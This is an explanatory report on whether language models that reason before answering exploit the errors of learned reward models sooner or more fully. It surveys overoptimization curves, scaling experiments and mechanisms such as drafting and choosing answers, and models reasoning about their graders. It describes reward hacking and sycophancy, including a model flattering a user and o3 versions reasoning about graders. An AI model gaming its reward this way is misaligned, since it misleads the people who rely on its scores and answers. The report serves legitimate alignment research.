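# Whether extended reasoning makes policies better at exploiting learned reward models

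## Learned reward models, overoptimization and extended reasoning

Companies that build chat models usually train them at some stage to score well with a reward model, a second model that has learned from human judgments (or another AI's) to predict which answers people prefer. These predictions are useful but imperfect, and a language model that trains against them for long enough starts to raise its score by exploiting the errors. Since late 2024, many language models have also written long stretches of reasoning before they answer. This raises the question of whether a model that reasons first finds and exploits a reward model's errors sooner, more fully or in different ways than a model that answers straight away.

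Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, made nearly this comparison. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B to write out its thinking before answering, and another on the same kind of examples with the thinking removed. They then trained both copies on the same 7,500 or so user requests, against the same reward model. In one variant, they planted an error in the reward, a bonus for any answer containing the word "absolutely". The thinking copy started using the word sooner, but both copies ended up using it in almost every answer. Whether the thinking copy was "better at exploiting" the reward model therefore depends on whether that means exploiting an error sooner or exploiting it more by the end of training.

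### Fitting a reward model to preferences

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which people read several answers to one prompt and mark which they prefer. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with a reward model, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The reward model is a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$.

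The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, ties those numbers to the comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that $a$ beats $b$ at $p_a/(p_a+p_b)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning; a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters to minimise

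$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs, which is the same as making the choices people actually made as probable as possible. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out, only differences in score matter here. Add ten to every score and no prediction changes, so a reward of 3 means nothing until someone has fixed where zero lies.

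Errors enter learned reward models in several ways. People disagree about which answers are better, and the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The comparisons also cover only some kinds of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers in the data are generally better, a reward model may learn that longer is always better and apply that rule to answers so long that it no longer holds.

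### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model in training is the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update to the parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Over many prompts this pushes up the expected score:

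$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big].$$

Most implementations subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the policy it started from. KL divergence measures how far the distribution of answers has moved. It is computed by sampling answers from the trained policy and averaging the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is now than at the start. It is zero if nothing has changed and large if the policy often writes answers that the starting policy almost never wrote. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization of the reward model.

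Best-of-n sampling also optimises against a reward model, but without any training. It draws n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the starting policy has an exact formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.4 for n = 10 and 3.6 for n = 100. Researchers like best-of-n because they can increase optimisation pressure by raising n.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and the gap between them

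The policy trains against a proxy reward, which should track the gold reward, ideally human preference. Collecting enough human judgments to plot a curve is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, fitted much smaller proxy models to most of those labels, and then optimised against the proxies while recording both the proxy and gold scores.

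One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy reward was the correct one, "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, the top-scoring answer was nonsense, a sentence explaining that a tornado is a swirling cloud of air full of sharp debris. The proxy reward rose to 0.90, while the gold reward fell to −0.34.

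Results for a single question are noisy (at n = 30,000 the winning answer was about potholes, and did better on both scores). The pattern is much clearer when averaged over many questions. As optimization continues, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward rises for a while and then falls. Gao and colleagues could describe these curves with short formulas. Overoptimization is training, or selecting, past the point where the gold reward starts to fall. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized policy may do very well on new prompts by the proxy, which is the wrong measure.

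With the two rewards on a common scale, the proxy-gold gap (proxy reward minus gold reward) is −0.25 for the sponge and 1.23 for the tornado. Gao and colleagues average this gap over many prompts and treat the result as an indication of how far a policy has exploited the proxy.

The gold reward is also an imperfect stand-in for human preferences. Gao and colleagues state that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, and they give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If both the gold reward and the proxy overrate an answer, the error does not show up in the gap between their scores. This matters particularly for reasoning models, because careful planning could produce more plausible answers.

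Policies can also exploit learned reward models without extended reasoning. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that answers directly, and it became extremely sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Lambert recounts that when a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", the reply began "That's incredibly powerful." Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such replies if it gives too much weight to being supportive. How much extended reasoning adds to the problem remains an open question.

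### Reasoning traces and verifiable rewards

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while thinking, before its answer. In an example Lambert prints, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was asked for a short poem about a goldfish and wrote several paragraphs on bowls, fins, sunlight, rhyme schemes and clichés to avoid before writing the poem. On hard problems, a trace can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In this report, a thinking policy writes a trace before answering, and a non-thinking policy doesn't.

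Long reasoning traces came into wide use through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a programmed check. For example, if a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, the check extracts its final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is a set of unit tests, which run the solution on known inputs. Lambert regards these rewards as much less prone to overoptimization, and reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) are more wary in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, arguing that a check on the final answer ignores the reasoning behind it, so a lucky guess with invented reasoning gets the same reward as a valid proof.

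Unit tests and learned reward models are both open to specification gaming, in which a model scores well on the stated criterion through behaviour the criterion's designers did not intend. Because gaming a unit test exploits a flaw in a program, while gaming a reward model exploits a pattern in what people approved of in the past, evidence about one bears on the other only by analogy.

In practice, reasoning models encounter both. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its large-scale reasoning training to prevent reward hacking (exploiting a flawed reward), and added preference-based rewards only at the last stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes that stage as intended to make the model more helpful and harmless. A model trained this way already has strong reasoning habits when it first trains against a learned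 reward model, whereas the two Llama copies had only a short course of imitation training beforehand.

### The objective with a trace in it

Bhaskar and colleagues write the thinking version of RLHF as a small change to the usual objective. The policy samples a trace $z$ from the prompt and then an answer $y$ from the prompt and the trace together:

$$\text{non-thinking:}\quad \max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

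$$\text{thinking:}\quad \max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

The reward is the same function in both lines, and it scores only the answer, not the trace $z$. Training still changes the trace, because an update that follows a high score makes the whole sequence more likely, including the reasoning before the answer. If the policy plans a better answer in one trace and a more flattering answer in another, both traces get the same credit when the two answers score the same.

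It also follows that thinking does not change the optimum. If either policy could produce any answer, both would have the same maximum value, reached by giving the highest-scoring answer to every prompt, even where the reward model's score is wrong. Any difference between the policies must come from the path they take during training and how far they have got when it stops.

KL divergence is awkward for comparing thinking and non-thinking policies because a thinking policy can drift in how it reasons as well as in what it answers. The divergence over trace and answer together is never smaller than the divergence over answers alone, so two policies with the same measured KL may have changed their answers by quite different amounts. Gao and colleagues found a related problem even without traces. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect, and they advise against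 using KL to compare methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Proxy reward is also the more sensible measure for comparing thinking and non-thinking policies.

### What "more thinking" and "better at exploiting" can mean

Researchers use "more thinking" to mean three different things. The first is thinking during training, where the policy writes reasoning traces while the reward model's scores are used to update its parameters, as with the thinking Llama copy. The second is a larger thinking budget in a finished model. The budget is the amount of reasoning a model may use, or does use, before answering, given in tokens or as an effort setting, such as low, medium or high in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Raising the budget doesn't change any parameters, so the model learns nothing new from a reward model, but it can bring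 out a habit learned in training or help the model find a way around a criterion in the prompt. The third is thinking by the reward model, where a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a score. This changes the proxy but not the policy's thinking, so it could make exploitation harder even if thinking policies turn out to be stronger exploiters.

"Better at exploiting" is just as vague. It may mean that the policy learns to exploit an error *sooner*, after fewer training steps. Speed alone is ambiguous, since a policy that learns everything faster will also reach good answers faster. It may mean a *larger proxy-gold gap at equal proxy reward*. If two policies both reach a proxy reward of 2.0, but one has a gold reward of 1.5 and the other 1.0, the second got more of its score from errors. The comparison holds proxy reward equal because a thinking policy may score higher by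 writing answers that people would also judge better, which is not exploitation. Or it may mean exploiting *subtler features*, which could make a policy more troublesome even without a larger gap, if nobody notices. Padding and needless bullet points are easy to spot and penalise, while a closing line that invites the user to keep chatting is harder to object to. Bhaskar and colleagues saw more of these closing lines and fewer bullet points from their thinking copy.

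Few experiments address more than one or two of these distinctions, so each result answers only part of the question. Testing a finished model at several reasoning budgets cannot show how fast it learned anything. The experiment with the planted word "absolutely" tested thinking during training and measured how fast the model learned to use the word. Both copies used it in nearly every answer by the end, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the thinking copy ended up exploiting the reward model more.

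## What reward-model scaling experiments predict for a stronger policy

A model usually answers better when it thinks first, so one way to guess how thinking will affect its exploitation of a reward model is to look at policies that are stronger for some other reason. The easiest thing to vary is size. Gao and colleagues (2022) found, contrary to their expectations, that a policy five times larger exploited the reward model about as much as the smaller one. Some later experiments got different results.

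### The two overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as well as two smaller ones that they excluded because they barely beat chance. In most runs, the policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 series, already trained to imitate human-written answers. They optimised it with either best-of-n or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and set the KL penalty to zero in nearly all the PPO runs. They shifted the rewards so that the starting policy scored zero on average, which means a positive gold reward is an improvement over that policy.

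The curves turned out to be simple once they measured distance from the starting policy by the square root of the KL divergence, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The gold reward $R$ followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it.

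The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, which gives

$$d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R=\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta-1}.$$

The same formulas give the point at which overoptimization erases the entire gain. Best-of-n reaches it at $d=\alpha/\beta$, which is twice the peak distance and four times the KL at the peak. Reinforcement learning reaches it at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times the peak distance and 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

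Both formulas are empirical fits, with no theoretical derivation. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near zero KL, where its slope goes to infinity, but Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. The best-of-n formula is more trustworthy because they chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (a KL of about 10).

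The quality of the proxy reward model strongly affects these curves. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the proxy's size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The formula for the peak's location has $\beta$ in an exponent, so a modest fall in $\beta$ moves the peak a long way. In a hypothetical case with $\alpha=1$, cutting $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gold reward at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

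Gao and colleagues suggest that the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reflect two kinds of error. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting answers by the proxy favours quality and noise in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. Gold reward therefore rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls. They link this steady shortfall to $\alpha$. They link $\beta$ to the downturn in gold reward, which they attribute mostly to answers unlike any the reward model saw in training, such as extremely long ones. On this account, a stronger policy would overoptimise sooner if it found such answers more quickly.

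### Larger policies against the same reward model

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy overoptimises faster by comparing policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, with the reward model fixed at 12 million. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same too, although the researchers had thought the larger policy might overoptimise substantially faster. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less before its peak. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results.

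A footnote in the paper strengthens the result by reporting that, after the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less far in KL than the smaller one. If both peak at the same KL, the larger policy needs more steps to reach its peak. So the larger policy was no better at exploiting the reward model, if that means learning an error sooner or ending up with a larger gap. The experiment recorded only scores, so we don't know whether the larger policy exploited subtler features.

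Gao and colleagues offer one tentative explanation. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ (a different quantity from the $\beta$ in the curves), the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A larger model may simply be a better prior, meaning a closer imitation of the people who wrote the demonstration answers. The evidence, errors included, is the same for both.

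If thinking works like extra size, a thinking policy should start with a higher score, gain less from optimizing against the reward model and exploit it about as much. But that assumption is very uncertain. The policies Gao and colleagues tested answered directly, and making such a policy bigger doesn't let it try out several answers before committing to one, as a thinking policy can in its trace. They also compared only two sizes, and say they may have missed a trend. Even the larger policy, a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, was far less capable than a current reasoning model. They warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the scaling laws may break down for models that can.

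*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to three sizes and a different kind of grader. The researchers trained policies to answer medical questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak language model, judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share it judged met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria for which the policy had newly won credit. They counted a credit as incorrect if three much stronger models all found that the answer did not meet the criterion.

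For a policy with 7 billion parameters, 39% of the new credit was incorrect at the first check and 65% by the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points. This measure approximates the share of each rise in score that is false, and it was almost the same for all three sizes. The false credit probably harmed actual performance, since the 7-billion-parameter policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. GPT-4o-mini was following instructions rather than predicting preferences it had learned from comparisons, so its errors may differ in kind from those of a learned reward model. Still, the result is what one would expect from Gao and colleagues' experiment.

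Their other observation, that larger policies gain less, also holds at a much larger scale. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters, using reward models trained on preference comparisons and on labels marking answers as correct or incorrect. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on maths, coding and science questions fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest. They did not measure a proxy-gold gap, so it is unclear whether the large policies exploited the reward model's errors more or just had less room to improve. The training reward kept rising long after most of the benchmark scores had levelled off, which is at least consistent with some exploitation.

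In one experiment, larger policies seemed to overoptimise less. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries against human-written ones. The smallest model started to get worse almost at once, while the largest was less prone to this. The smaller models also relied more on length. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a plain quadratic in $d$, so there is no reason to think its logarithm is special.

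This comparison can't separate the effect of a stronger policy from that of a better reward model. In DPO, the implicit reward for an answer depends on how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and larger reward models are harder to overoptimise. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's advantage could come entirely from being a better reward model.

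The clearest evidence on the other side comes from creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all with thinking switched off, on the verdicts of a 4-billion-parameter judge that compared pairs of stories. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest gold rating of the four, but it peaked earliest, at around step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest at about step 460, near the end of the run.

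The pattern after the peak looks like textbook overoptimization. In one comparison, the judge's rating of the 4-billion-parameter policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings are on separate scales, so only their directions are comparable. Larger policies may thus find a judge's weaknesses sooner, as Raychev and colleagues suggest, though they add that their curves don't identify a mechanism.

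This result is tentative, partly because each curve is a single training run. The researchers also located peaks by training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared them by KL, and the researchers' KL records are too incomplete to redo the comparison that way. An earlier peak in steps may therefore only reflect faster learning in general. When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning, larger policies reached higher gold ratings and the early peak did not appear, so the 8-billion-parameter policy's early peak depended on the judge as well as on the policy's size. This fits the idea that extra strength matters when a grader has errors that only a stronger policy can exploit, and matters little when every policy can exploit them.

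Older evidence from outside language models also shows that greater ability can make exploitation worse. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, who trained agents on misspecified rewards in a varied set of reinforcement learning environments. They varied the agents' ability by changing model capacity, how finely the agents could control their actions, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones. In some cases, agents past a certain level of ability switched to a qualitatively different behaviour, and the true reward dropped sharply.

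The two findings can be partly reconciled. A stronger agent would get a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward if it had moved further along the same curve, past the peak. Gao and colleagues compared their two policies along the length of the curve and found that both followed nearly the same one. The abrupt changes are harder to reconcile with smooth scaling laws. If some exploits need a minimum level of ability, a curve fitted to policies below that level can't be used to predict them, and both sizes of GPT-3 could have been below it. Thinking might raise a policy above that level without changing its size. None of the language-model experiments described so far could have detected this, because none compared thinking and non-thinking policies.

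### Why KL cannot compare different optimizers

Most of these curves have KL divergence on the horizontal axis. This works well for comparing runs that use the same method, as Gao and colleagues' two policies did, but not for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL for the same effect because it moves the policy in a different way.

Best-of-n only chooses among answers sampled from the starting policy, so its KL divergence from that policy grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of training roughly quadruples it. Much of this movement away from the starting policy is unrelated to reward.

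A policy can reach a high KL without exploiting the reward model, and it can fully exploit a particular error at a low KL. Suppose a policy starts half of its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and training happens to make it always use "Sure". The change makes no difference to readers and may not affect the reward, but it raises the KL by $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Ten independent changes of this kind add 6.9, which is more than the KL of picking the best of a thousand answers. But if one answer in twenty already contains a word that the reward model overrates, a policy can put that word in every answer with a KL of as little as $\log 20$, or about 3.0.

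Hou and colleagues found a similar result when they compared two reinforcement learning algorithms. GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, moved the policy much further from its starting point than PPO did. Yet with the 32-billion-parameter reward model and four answers per prompt, the two policies' average benchmark scores were 53.6 and 53.5.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty protects against exploitation. In their runs, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, and its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. If the result holds generally, a developer who drops the penalty loses some protection against exploitation but could get the same protection from a shorter training run.

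KL is an especially poor measure of optimization for thinking policies, since a long trace can contain hundreds of harmless habits, such as saying "Sure", that raise it. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward avoids this problem, but the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning still don't match exactly. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger proxy-gold gap than best-of-n at the same proxy reward, but later peaked at a higher gold reward.

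### The limit set by preference data

Another approach is to ask how much true improvement the reward model's training data could support with any optimiser. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, and that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped considerably, but making four passes over the same ones made no difference. They found no simple formula for the effect of data.

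Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They start from a deliberately simple model. Imagine a huge stock of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each answer suitable with probability $p$. Someone compares $M$ pairs of answers, and a policy sees the results and picks a suitable answer. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The informed policy's average gain over it, $\Delta$, then satisfies

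$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$K$ is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move on average from the starting policy. $p$ is a crude proxy for how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others. The smaller of the two terms in the minimum sets the limit.

The proof is short, and it has a separate argument for each term. For the KL budget, a standard inequality from information theory gives

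$$\Delta\le \frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}\qquad\text{for every } t>0.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw early in their curves.

A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different answers, and on average at most $2pM$ of them suit the prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any other answer, so it can expect only $\mu$ from those. At best, it picks the top answer out of roughly $2pM$ random draws. The highest of that many draws from a normal distribution averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$ above the mean.

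The limit grows with the square root of a logarithm of the amount of data, so adding data raises it slowly. If $pM$ is 1,000, the data can support a true gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. With a hundred times as much data, the limit is 4.9. When $pM$ is 1,000, the limit stops rising once the KL budget reaches 7.6, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 5,400. Beyond that point, picking from more answers, training for longer or searching more cleverly cannot raise it. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a policy can get within a constant factor of the bound. They advise scaling the KL budget with $\log(pM)$.

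The bound limits the true gain but not the proxy reward. Once the true gain reaches its limit, each further point of proxy reward adds a point to the gap between proxy and gold reward, provided both are measured on the same scale. From then on, a policy that optimises harder, whether because it is larger or because it uses extended reasoning, can only widen the gap.

The bound does not imply that gold reward will fall, however. The proof that the limit is nearly attainable uses a proxy that gives each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With such a proxy, average proxy reward equals average gold reward, so optimising harder never lowers average gold reward. Real reward models are worse than this ideal, so optimising against them can lower gold reward, which is consistent with the declines that Gao and colleagues measured.

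To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. Then they drew 8,192 answers from a fixed model to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain that best-of-n achieved with each proxy.

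For the smallest proxy, the curve $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for growth proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for growth proportional to $M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained 98.9% and 97.2% for the larger proxies. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's choices, it explained between 95% and 96%.

These fits are excellent, but each curve uses ten trained models, and $\log M$ without the square root fit almost as well. It reached 99.0% for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better with noisy labels. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that the benefit of extra preference data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, especially because the gold rewards for the four prompts the researchers examined were visibly skewed rather than normal.

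A bigger limitation for this question is that Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. Besides best-of-n, they tried tilting, which reweights the 8,192 sampled answers in favour of those with high proxy rewards, as an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It gave nearly the same results as best-of-n. But both methods can only choose among answers the fixed model had already written, while a trained policy can learn to write answers that would never have turned up in 8,192 tries, and a reward model is least reliable on such answers. The researchers leave policy training and tests with human preferences to future work.

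The assumption that the starting policy knows nothing about the rewards also matters for thinking, because a real language model knows a lot about what makes an answer good before it sees any comparisons. If thinking lets it notice an arithmetic slip or remember a relevant fact, its answers improve without using the preference data, and the bound doesn't apply to that improvement. Thinking can therefore raise $\mu$, the policy's starting level, but it can't extract more information about people's preferences from $M$ comparisons than they contain. Two policies trained against the same reward model, one thinking and one not, share that limit. If the thinking policy improves faster, it has more of its training left in which to exploit the reward model's errors.

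## How thinking could speed up or slow down exploitation

The reward model never reads the reasoning trace, so thinking can affect exploitation only by changing which answers the policy submits. There are reasonable arguments that thinking could lead the policy sooner to answers the reward model overrates, and that it could steer the policy away from them. The disagreement is largely about how much the policy's own judgment of answers shares the reward model's mistakes.

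### Why thinking might speed exploitation up

A policy that answers directly submits its first attempt, while a thinking policy can draft several answers in its trace and submit the one it rates highest. If its ratings resemble the reward model's, each answer it submits has already been selected for a high reward-model score. This only works if the trace contains real alternatives and the policy internally estimates how good each one is, then uses those estimates to choose which to submit.

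Reinforcement learning can produce the drafting. Bhaskar and colleagues found that their thinking policy often planned in a straight line before training against the reward model, and often went back to refine earlier parts of its plan afterwards. According to a theorem in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), reinforcement learning will lead a model to think if thinking raises its expected reward. The argument does not require the extra reward to come from better answers.

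There is also evidence that models have an internal estimate of how well they are doing. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) reports a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, that behaves like a running estimate of whether the current attempt will succeed. On competition maths problems, activation along this direction drops just before the model backtracks with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". Artificially raising the activation made the model backtrack less, and lowering it made the model backtrack more. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports that a small probe can predict expected reward from a policy's hidden states. This is weaker evidence because the probe predicts how well the policy will do on a prompt overall, not which of two drafts is better.

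The weakest premise is that the model chooses according to its estimate. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to rank the possible moves of three models navigating a small grid. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the probe picked the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. However, a probe fitted to the right answers may pick up information that the model never uses to rate moves. These models also had to name one action at a time, so longer reasoning might close some of the gap.

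Reinforcement learning may also teach a policy which drafts to keep. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat a reasoning trace as a series of drafts, each followed by a decision to keep it or try again. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on multiplication and then tested it on problems of other sizes, including harder ones. After reinforcement learning, the model still rejected roughly 40% to 60% of its wrong drafts on the hardest problems, while a copy trained only to imitate examples of reflection almost stopped rejecting them. If one draft in five is right, a model that keeps every right draft and rejects half of the wrong ones, trying again after each rejection, gets a right final answer one time in three. The experiment rewarded correctness. With a learned reward model, the same process could teach a policy to keep the drafts that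 the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates.

In practice, though, many reasoning traces contain few alternative answers to choose from. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models did after reaching a first candidate answer. Most of the reflection that followed reaffirmed that answer, and usually less than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. However, these problems each had a single correct answer. An essay or a piece of advice can nearly always be changed a little, which gives a policy more room to adjust it to what a grader rewards.

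A policy can also use its trace to reason about the grader. If it can infer that graders favor a confident tone, it doesn't have to discover this by trial and error. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that policies can come to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found versions of OpenAI's o3 that reasoned explicitly about graders.

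But by thinking, a policy can only work out errors that make some sense. Thinking about human preferences wouldn't suggest a bonus for the word "absolutely", for example. Other errors are so easy to exploit that thinking adds nothing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that training will favour a shortcut if it predicts reward as well as real reasoning does and is easier to learn. Their theorem takes both conditions as given, which comes close to assuming its conclusion. Still, the conditions are plausible for padding or bullet points, which a policy can add to almost any answer without planning.

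Finally, thinking could speed up exploitation by making the policy's outputs more varied. Training can reinforce only behavior that the policy sometimes produces. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that the reward model overrates. A group of eight answers then has a 0.8% chance of including it. If varied reasoning traces make the phrase ten times as common, the chance rises to 7.7%, giving training far more opportunities to reinforce it.

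Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, provide some support. They made small reasoning models think longer by inserting "Wait" each time a trace was about to end, and answers became more varied in the one model they checked for this. But the extra variety had no particular direction. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Ghosal and colleagues explain this with two bell curves, one for the policy's answers and one for the reward. Widening the answer curve helps when its centre is far from the reward's peak, but too much widening spreads the answers too thinly. In the same way, variety could help a policy find a reward model error far from its usual answers, though many of its other answers would score low. A developer can also get more variety from a non-thinking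 policy by sampling less predictable words, so this advantage isn't unique to thinking.

### Why thinking might slow exploitation down

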